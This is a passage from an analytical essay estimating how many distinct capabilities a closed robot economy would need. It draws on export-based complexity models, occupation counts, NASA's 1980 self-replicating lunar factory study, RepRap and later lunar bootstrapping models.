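| SITC, 772 products | 0.5 | 19.6% | 65 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 11 |
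| SITC, 772 products | 1 | 13.5% | 80 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 14 |
| Customs codes, 5,109 products | 0.5 | 12.6% | 70 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 18 |
| Customs codes, 5,109 products | 1 | 8.5% | 70 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 21 |

The total number of capabilities is fairly stable, but the number per product nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. This is probably partly because the customs data cover 232 countries and territories, while the SITC data cover only 129. Adding small islands that export little lowers the density, and in the model a lower density means that products are harder to make.

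### Why 70 and not 700

Pairs of products give more information about the number of capabilities than single products do, because pairs reflect how much the two products' required capabilities overlap.

With N = 70 and 21 capabilities per product, two random products have about 6 capabilities in common. A country that makes one of them needs only about 15 more for the other, so it makes the other with a probability of 0.89^14.7, or 18 percent, which is twice the overall density. If there were 700 capabilities and each product still needed 21, two products would share fewer than one on average, and the probability would be 9 percent, barely above the density. *Across Time and (Product) Space* reports that the most common proximities in trade data for 2005 are roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which is closer to the result for 70 capabilities.

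But exports can overlap for reasons that the model rules out. Some countries have far more capabilities than others, and products in the same industry need similar capabilities. Suppose the world had 700 capabilities in ten separate groups of 70, and each product drew on only one group. Two products from the same group would overlap exactly as they would in a world with 70 capabilities. Without groups, the model can match strong overlap only if N is small, so 70 is probably too low.

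*Across Time and (Product) Space* makes a related criticism and groups capabilities into blocks, so that products tend to combine related ones. It also lets a country partly make up for a missing capability with similar ones it already has. This version reproduces the clusters in real trade better, but its capabilities are not meant to correspond to real ones, so it gives no better estimate of their total number.

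Hausmann and Hidalgo themselves conclude only that the handful of factors of production in most economic models, such as labour and capital, is too few to explain the pattern of world exports. That conclusion is much safer than the figure of 70.

### Ten missing capabilities

The fitted model predicts fairly well how many countries export each product, but does much worse on how many products each country exports. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, its error is about 0.1 for products and 0.3 to 0.4 for countries. It does worse on countries because it assigns them all the same r. With N = 70, nearly all countries in the model have between 57 and 68 capabilities, and real countries differ by more than that.

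Hausmann and Hidalgo therefore gave each country its own r, calculated from the number of products it exports. The match improved a great deal, as expected when a model gains one adjustable number per country. They take the improvement as a sign that countries differ widely in their capabilities.

For a country with k of the N capabilities, the expected share of products it can make is (1 − q(1 − k/N))^N. The values in the bottom row of the earlier table give these results:

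| Capabilities, out of 70 | Products it can make, out of 5,109 | Products gained from one more capability |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 9 | 4 |
| 60 | 234 | 87 |
| 68 | 2,788 | 989 |

A country with half of all capabilities makes nothing, and one that lacks only ten capabilities makes less than 5 percent of products. Hausmann and Hidalgo call this the quiescence trap. A country with few capabilities has little reason to acquire another because it would gain almost nothing, while a country with many can combine each new capability with those it already has. The trap gets worse as products require a larger share of all capabilities, or as the total number of capabilities grows.

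The trap assumes that capabilities arrive one at a time, regardless of which products they would complete. Planners of a robot economy could instead choose products first and acquire all the capabilities those products need together. They would have no easy starting point in the fitted model, where about 95 percent of products need between 14 and 29 capabilities, but real economies include simpler products.

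Making even a few products also requires most of the capabilities. If each product needs a random 30 percent of the 70 capabilities, five products together need about 58 and ten need about 68. A robot economy that made even ten of its own inputs would therefore need almost the full set. Real machine parts share more capabilities than random draws would, as the shaft and bearings did in the pump economy, so a robot economy could probably make a well-chosen set of products with fewer.

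### A total that grows with the product list

Hausmann and Hidalgo had to try different values of N, the number of capabilities. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (Utkovski, Pradier and colleagues, 2017) estimates that number while splitting the export table into two smaller tables. One records which countries have which hidden features, and the other gives each feature a weight for every product. The more weight a country's features have for valves, for example, the more likely the country is to export them.

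The number of features comes from a statistical model called the Indian buffet process. Countries are customers who pass an endless buffet in turn, and features are the dishes. Customer c takes each dish that m earlier customers have tried with probability m/c, then tries an average of α/c new dishes, where α is a parameter. Later customers try fewer new dishes on average, but the total has no fixed limit, so the number of features can be inferred from the data. Utkovski and colleagues changed the standard process to let diversified countries have many more features than others.

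Utkovski and colleagues found 15 features, plus a base feature that every country has, in 2010 data for 126 countries and 744 products. Data for 1995 gave 16 plus the base. When they switched to a list of 4,890 customs codes for 2010, the number rose to 42 plus the base, although the world's industries were the same. For example, the single clothing feature became three.

Some of the 42 features are hard to interpret as capabilities. Four belong to just one country each, and the leading products of one of these include rye grass seed, parts for pneumatic hand tools, bed linen and bird skins. The features do help predict new exports, though. Utkovski and colleagues used their model to predict which products were most likely to join each country's exports, and 32 to 44 percent of them did so within four years, compared with 7 percent of products picked at random.

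These features differ from Hausmann and Hidalgo's capabilities because their weights are added together. A country may export valves because of any one of several features, so lacking one doesn't reduce its valve exports to zero. The features therefore resemble groups of products that countries tend to export together. One covers medicines and related chemicals, and another covers machine tools and their parts. Making a machine tool takes casting, grinding, motors and electronics, but these all count as one feature. Both 15 and 42 are therefore almost certainly too low as counts of separate abilities.

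### Counting job titles

Schetter and colleagues used occupations in place of hidden capabilities. They used American staffing records for 2002 to identify which of 444 occupations each of 88 industries employed. Leather tanning employed the fewest, 39, and navigational and electromedical instruments employed the most, 204. Semiconductors and other electronic components employed 175.

The lists depend on where statisticians draw the boundary of an industry. Motor vehicle manufacturing has 59 occupations, fewer than apparel accessories, while motor vehicle parts manufacturing has 186. Carmakers buy most of their parts, so the abilities needed to make them count toward the parts industry.

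Schetter and colleagues then worked out which occupations each of 140 countries had. If a country specialised in exporting an industry's products, they assumed it had every occupation that industry employed in the United States. Angola specialised only in oil and gas extraction, which gave it 138 occupations. The Netherlands had the most, 397, and the average was 302.

The results suggest that new industries mostly reuse existing skills. Between 1992 and 2016, Vietnam moved from 14 industries, including footwear and furniture, into a dozen more, including computers and semiconductors. By this method, it needed only about 40 new occupations, or three or four per new industry, whereas the average industry uses 126 occupations. The 40 included computer hardware engineers, materials scientists and assemblers of electromechanical equipment.

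Occupations also help to predict which industries a country will enter, so they contain real information about capabilities. Over five-year periods, countries entered 5 to 7 percent of the industries for which they already had most of the skills, and 1 to 2 percent of those for which they had the fewest. Predictions based only on which products countries export together did about as well. Even models that used both measures and controlled for country, industry and period explained no more than 8 percent of the variation in which industries countries entered.

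Schetter and colleagues also looked for the quiescence trap. Countries with fewer than about 270 occupations had few industries, and above that level the number of industries rose steeply. Qatar had 214 occupations and 5 industries, Albania had 298 and 21, and Germany had 387 and 47. This is weak evidence for the trap, because the method would produce such a curve anyway. A country's first industry adds every occupation it employs, while later industries add only the few that earlier ones did not employ.

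### Air traffic controllers in twelve countries

Some of the inferred skills are clearly wrong. According to the occupation data, only 12 countries have air traffic controllers, because aerospace manufacturing is the only one of the 88 industries that employs them, and only 12 countries specialise in it. Airports, which employ controllers everywhere, are not in the data. By the same method, all 140 countries have chemists, chemical engineers and computer programmers, including Angola, where their presence is inferred from the oil industry. Having chemists does not mean that a country can make the chemicals a chip plant needs.

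Afghanistan has 376 occupations, four fewer than the United States and more than Italy or Sweden. The likely cause is the specialisation test, which uses shares of exports. A country with very small total exports can pass the test for an advanced industry with a few shipments, which may even be re-exported goods. It is then assigned every occupation found in that industry in the United States.

The method applies American staffing from 2002 to every country and every year. Schetter and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive and suggest separate lists for developing countries. The problem is greater for a robot economy, which would not need to follow the American division of labour. The 444 occupations include child care workers, restaurant cooks and dental hygienists. Most of the 15 that appear in nearly every industry are office jobs, such as bookkeepers, secretaries and financial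 managers. Removing work that exists only because factories employ people would shorten the list considerably.

Schetter and colleagues point out that an occupation is a bundle of tasks and that two occupations can involve many of the same skills, which inflates the count of 444. But one job title can also cover abilities that are not interchangeable, such as coarse and fine grinding, which lowers the count.

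The figure of 70 has the opposite weakness. Each of Hausmann and Hidalgo's capabilities is a group of interchangeable inputs, so one could cover several occupations, or something that isn't an occupation, such as a port, a postal service or a set of regulations. Nobody can check the grouping, because the 70 have no names. A planner could at least go through the 444 occupations and remove irrelevant ones, such as dental hygienists.

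### Machines from abroad

Both counts leave out inputs that countries can easily import. A bearing factory can buy its grinding machines from abroad, so it needs people who can run them but not people who can build them. A robot economy without trade would have to build the machines as well as run them.

The figures per product are much too low for a closed economy, because the 21 capabilities or 126 occupations behind an average product or industry cover only the work done in the exporting country. Trade also reduces these figures over time. Hausmann and Hidalgo give the example of shirts. A shirtmaker may once have had to master design, choosing cloth, cutting, sewing, branding and distribution, but a country can now enter the business by cutting and sewing to order. Someone still has to do the other work, and a closed economy would have to do all of it itself.

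The world totals are less affected by this, because the world as a whole imports nothing. The abilities needed to build grinding machines, for example, are counted in the countries that export the machines. The relevant comparison for a closed robot economy is therefore the whole list, not any one country. Even the Netherlands, with 397 of the 444 occupations, depends on foreign machines and materials.

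This dependence is common. Of the features that Utkovski and colleagues found, about 31 countries have the one for vehicles and their parts, but only about 15 have the one for machine tools. At least half of the countries that specialise in vehicles therefore do not specialise in the machines that make them, though some may still build a few machine tools for their own use.

The occupation total also leaves out construction, power generation and farming, because the 88 industries are all mines and factories. Construction alone would make up almost a fifth of output in the fastest-growing economy in Binder's model. But factories employ some of the same trades, including elevator installers, so the number of missing occupations may be modest.

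### When skills can be copied

Schetter and colleagues chose occupations because workers seldom move between countries and their skills are hard to replace. An accountant, for example, cannot do a car engineer's job. Neither reason would apply in the same way to robots.

If a skill is a trained control program, a second factory can copy it from the first. Vietnam took 24 years to build up about 40 new occupations among its own people. A new robot factory with suitable robots could install all the programs that existing factories use. The 444 occupations would then be more like skills to develop once than obstacles for every new site. The quiescence trap would also weaken, because acquiring a skill with no immediate use would take very little effort.

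Copying changes the number of capabilities as well as the cost. If one program could do the work of both a lathe operator and a grinder, the two occupations would count as one capability. A program that could do all 444 jobs would reduce the count to one, although the economy would still need lathes, furnaces and grinding machines.

Some know-how would also remain tied to particular equipment, as it was for Renesas's chips after the 2011 earthquake. A copied program might therefore need weeks or months of adjustment on a new production line, and could fail if the materials were slightly different. As skills became easy to copy, the number of distinct machines, materials and processes, which a list of occupations leaves out, would matter more.

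## Closure studies: NASA's self-replicating factory of 1980

In a closure study, engineers work out what a factory must contain to build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) contains the best-known example, a design for a robot factory on the Moon. A NASA summer study produced the design in about ten weeks in 1980. Nobody has built the factory, so its figures are design estimates.

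### What the factory gets for free

The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts. It picks up parts until it finds the one its instructions call for, joins the parts into a copy of itself, and then copies the instructions. The machine makes none of the parts itself. Freitas and Gilbreath mention an even easier case, a robot that only has to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The claim that a machine can copy itself therefore means little without a list of what the machine is given.

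The NASA team planned to take these supplies away in stages, which the study's chapter *Feasibility* describes. A robot arm would first assemble a copy of itself, and later other products, from finished parts. Next it would get only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts. Finally it would get only soil and rock. Engineers have managed the easiest stage. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2003 robot that assembled a copy of itself from ready-made modules in 135 seconds.

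### A 100-tonne seed

The team called the initial factory a seed. It would cover a disc 120 metres across and make 100 tonnes of components a year, enough to build one copy of itself.

| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Roof of solar cells | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts making | 0.1 to 20 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
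| Warehouse, transport and fixed assembly robots | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The rows add up to the lower total only if the seed has no microchip plant. The team listed that plant separately, at 3 tonnes in one place and 7 in another.

The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value and did not derive it from a list of everything the factory had to do. It fell within the range of earlier estimates, which were 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-replicating lunar factories and 433 tonnes for a self-copying space probe, and it was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. The team did find that some equipment could not be made much smaller. The smallest practical acid plant for extracting metals, for example, weighed about a tonne.

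*Feasibility* divides closure into matter, energy and information. Energy was the simplest, because the factory could extend its solar roof as it grew. The factory needed between 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts. For information, the team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, and that the computers running the seed would need about 16 billion bits. Both would fit on a cheap memory card today. These figures measure storage and give little idea of how hard it would be to write programs that could run and repair the factory. People on Earth could direct the robots remotely, in which case the factory would be closed for matter but not for information.

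### From 84 elements to 18

American industry used 84 chemical elements. A lunar factory that needed all of them would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because many are so rare in lunar soil. The team cut the list to 18 elements, along with 12 types of mineral and 11 other chemicals for processing them. The appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* explains that the team arrived at this list by starting with the materials that the factory's parts needed, adding whatever was needed to produce those materials, and repeating that step until nothing new appeared.

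Boron, which chipmakers add to silicon, shows how the list grew. Extracting and purifying it required sulphuric acid, calcium chloride and chlorine. Making sulphuric acid normally takes a platinum or vanadium catalyst, but both metals are scarce on the Moon, so the team listed pumice, powdered ceramic and iron oxide as substitutes, all of which the factory would have in plenty. Building the list was much like tracing everything upstream of a robot on a product map, except that the designers could change a recipe whenever it required something new.

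The team also checked quantities. For each element n, it calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of new factory:

R(n) = O(n) / (E(n) · I(n)).

O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that processing recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Suppose a factory is 30 percent iron and 1 percent copper. Lunar soil is about 13 percent iron, so R for iron is 2.4. Copper makes up 14 parts per million of the soil, so R for copper is about 750. If the factory processes 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output, and no other element is scarce, it has 99 percent of the materials it needs by mass but almost no copper for its motors.

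| Composition of the factory | Elements | Soil needed per kg of factory |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average American use of non-fuel minerals | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| NASA's design | 18 | 45 kg |

All three reached 90 percent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last 10 percent took 10 to 1,000 times as much soil.

In its detailed budget, the team assumed 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, or 4,000 tonnes a year, which would yield at most 4 kilograms of boron. Losing all the boron would lower closure by mass by only 0.004 percentage points, but the factory could no longer make chips as designed. The hydrogen supply was even tighter, because water, ammonia and other chemicals would take 95 percent of the 200 kilograms from the soil, leaving 5 percent to cover losses. The team concluded that the 18 elements could probably give virtually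 complete materials closure, but did not check every component.

### A million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds

A factory can have the right metals and still be unable to make its own parts. Proving that it can make them would require a list of every screw, spring and shaft. The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that compiling and checking such a list would take tens of thousands of hours, even for a simple system. The team had no such list, so it assumed that an average part weighed 100 grams and that the seed contained 1,000 copies of each kind. The resulting estimate of a million parts of 1,000 kinds is only as reliable as those assumptions.

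Industry had about 300 distinct ways of making parts, and the team thought four (plaster casting, depositing metal from vapour, extrusion and laser machining) would be enough for the seed, apart from its electronics. There is some evidence from real factories that a few processes can make many parts. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a system of six computer-controlled machine tools at the American company Ingersoll-Rand that could make about 500 different parts, but it worked from supplied metal and did not make its own tools.

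*Feasibility* gives a condition for the list of parts to be finite. Each part may require new equipment, which adds parts of its own. If every part adds m new kinds on average, and m is below 1, a list that starts with 1,000 kinds ends with

1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − m).

If m is 0.5, the final list has 2,000 kinds. If m is 0.95, it has 20,000, and if m is 1 or more, it never ends. The team had no estimate of m, but it pointed out that the world economy already makes all the machines that make its machines, so a finite list must exist. That argument is sound, but it sets no useful limit on the list's length.

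### How 96 percent can mean 30 percent

The figure of 90 to 96 percent closure often associated with the NASA study comes from earlier designs for space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 percent were "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which were light enough to send from Earth. The NASA team aimed for 100 percent closure but never demonstrated it.

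A factory that is 96 percent closed by mass imports 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes it builds, but making those 4 tonnes may require most of the capabilities needed to make all 100. Suppose a factory builds 100-kilogram robots with 100 parts each. It makes the frames and motors from its own metal and imports the rest.

| Component | Mass | Parts | Capabilities it adds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
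| Frame | 80 kg | 60 | casting, cutting | made |
| Motors | 16 kg | 20 | coil winding | made |
| Bearings | 3 kg | 12 | heat treatment, grinding | imported |
| Chips | 1 kg | 8 | crystal growing, lithography, etching, doping, packaging | imported |

The factory is 96 percent closed by mass, 80 percent by number of parts and 30 percent by capability, since it has three of the ten capabilities in the table. The capability figure depends on how finely the table divides the work. If chipmaking counted as one capability, that figure would rise to 50 percent.

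Closure also depends on which stages of production are counted. One factory design, described on the National Space Society's website, would make about 100,000 tonnes of satellite components a year with 4,400 tonnes of materials and parts from Earth. Workers would add another 3,400 tonnes of parts from Earth when they assembled the satellites. By mass, imports are 4.4 percent of the factory's output but about 7.5 percent of the finished satellites.

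A factory's imports grow as it does. If a 100-tonne factory doubles every year and stays 96 percent closed, it imports 4 tonnes in its first year and about 4,100 tonnes in its eleventh. Launch costs would make this a serious problem on the Moon, but shipping 4,100 tonnes is easy on Earth, where a robot economy could trade for its chips as long as suppliers could expand fast enough.

### A printer that makes half its parts, or an eighth

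RepRap is a 3D printer that people have used to help make copies of itself. It prints plastic parts, and its owner buys the rest and assembles the new machine. Jones and colleagues report that the first copy was working in May 2008.

The printer makes 48 percent of its own parts if nuts, bolts and washers are left out. These fasteners are 73 percent of all the parts, so counting them lowers the figure to 13 percent. The second version weighs 7 kilograms and contains 1.1 litres of printed plastic, which would weigh at most about 1.4 kilograms, so closure by mass is at most about 20 percent. Measured by capability, the printer contributes little more than melting plastic and placing it accurately. It doesn't make the plastic, the motors or the electronics.

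Simple changes to the design can raise the score. Some users raised the share of self-made parts to 57 percent by replacing the ball bearings with plain bearings, which the printer can make. Gluing the machine together would remove most of the fasteners but make repairs harder. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, estimated that a redesign could raise the share to 67 percent, and that three new print heads, for resin, flexible plastic and a conductive metal alloy, could raise it to 94 percent. The RepRap website later gave a figure of 70 percent. Sells expected that even the 94 percent version would need motors, a heating element and some electronics from outside.

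### Starting with cruder machines

A factory could also start well short of closure and add abilities as it grows. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, modelled a lunar industry that develops over six generations of equipment. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It makes poor alloys, so the next generation has to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Later generations make better materials and more of their own electronics. Shipments from Earth total 12 to 41 tonnes.

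Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first set, or 5 percent. A factory that could make everything else would be 95 percent closed by mass. The target for the third generation is to make 90 percent of the electronics on the Moon, including circuit boards and simple components but not chips. If electronics were still 5 percent of the mass, imports would be half a percent, but the industry still could not make chips.

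Closing that gap takes much more than half a percent of the effort. The third generation has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the original set, partly so that the fourth can put up dust-free buildings for chipmaking. The fourth also builds lithography machines using chips from Earth, and the fifth makes its own chips. Metzger and colleagues found that without this step, the mass of imported chips would grow exponentially and soon cost too much to launch.

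The model shows why a growing lunar industry would benefit from full closure, but it is weaker evidence that such a small industry could achieve it. Metzger and colleagues set targets for the share of electronics made on the Moon, and their spreadsheet tracks the mass and output of each type of equipment, not the steps needed to make a lithography machine. In the slower of their two main cases, the industry levels off near 100 tonnes, which they take as agreement with the NASA study. The match adds little support because NASA's 100 tonnes was a trial value.

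### Can redesign shorten the list?

All these projects shorten the list by accepting worse parts. NASA's 18 elements don't include copper, so the factory would cut its wire from thin aluminium sheet and insulate it with fibres spun from molten rock. Its machines would stand on cast basalt bases. The team also advised against specifying a finer finish than a part needs, because looser tolerances allow simpler processes. Replacing a rare material or a difficult process can remove a whole branch of suppliers.

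In a 2026 online forum discussion of automated industry, an engineer suggested a similar change for robots: replacing large electric motors with hydraulic joints, since a small motor can control a valve that releases much more power. This would reduce the need for copper windings and power electronics, but it would add a need for valves with closely fitted parts, good seals and clean oil.

The need for precision is harder to avoid through design. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, 100 times coarser than a bearing ground to a micrometre. NASA's design relied on a laser to finish parts more accurately, and the factory would have to make that laser too. The RepRap team rejected every printing process that needed a laser because they thought a printer probably couldn't make one. Plain bearings are good enough for RepRap, which positions its nozzle to within a tenth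 of a millimetre, but they would not suit every machine tool.

Electronics are harder still. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a proposal by the engineer Gregory Chirikjian to control lunar robots with relays and vacuum tubes, which a factory could make from lunar materials without a chip plant. His group's early demonstration circuits used transistors. Relays might control a simple vehicle, but the NASA seed needed about 16 billion bits to operate. If each bit took one relay weighing a gram, the relays would weigh 16,000 tonnes, 160 times as much as the seed. Magnetic memory would be lighter but would need its own materials and processes.

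A robot economy could still avoid the most advanced chips in many machines. A motor controller, for example, needs far less computing power than a robot that can repair unfamiliar equipment. Redesigning machines could therefore greatly reduce the number of advanced chips, but if the economy needs even a few, it must make them or trade for them. Making them requires unusually tight control of the manufacturing process. The engineer in the forum discussion pointed out that the chipmaker TSMC has to collect gigabytes of data from each machine to keep its newest processes stable.

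### How small could a closed economy be?

No one has reliably estimated the smallest population that could sustain modern technology. Metzger and colleagues cite the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who estimated in the 1980s that an orbiting colony would need more than 10,000 people, working in manufacturing, to pay for itself. Such a colony would not have to be self-sufficient, because it could buy goods from Earth as well as sell to it. A population that had to make everything itself would probably need to be much larger, because each person can master only a few trades.

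Robots weaken the link between population and skills. In Metzger and colleagues' slower case, the lunar industry reaches full closure with 60 humanoid robots and 156 tonnes of equipment. Sixty workers would be far too few if each had one trade, but robots that share software could each do hundreds of jobs. It is more doubtful that 156 tonnes of equipment could include all the necessary machines.

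One participant in the forum discussion asked for the smallest fully closed manufacturing loop that today's industry could reach. The replies suggested ways to simplify machines but gave no number. *Feasibility* likewise says that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

NASA's lists allow a rough count of capabilities. The design has four processes for making ordinary parts and 11 kinds of chemical unit, or 15 capabilities if each counts as one. But the unit that extracts metals with acid has 34 pieces of equipment, including precipitators, centrifuges and distillation towers. Counting each piece separately would raise the total to 48, although some pieces probably do the same job. Neither figure includes mining, assembly or the chip plant.
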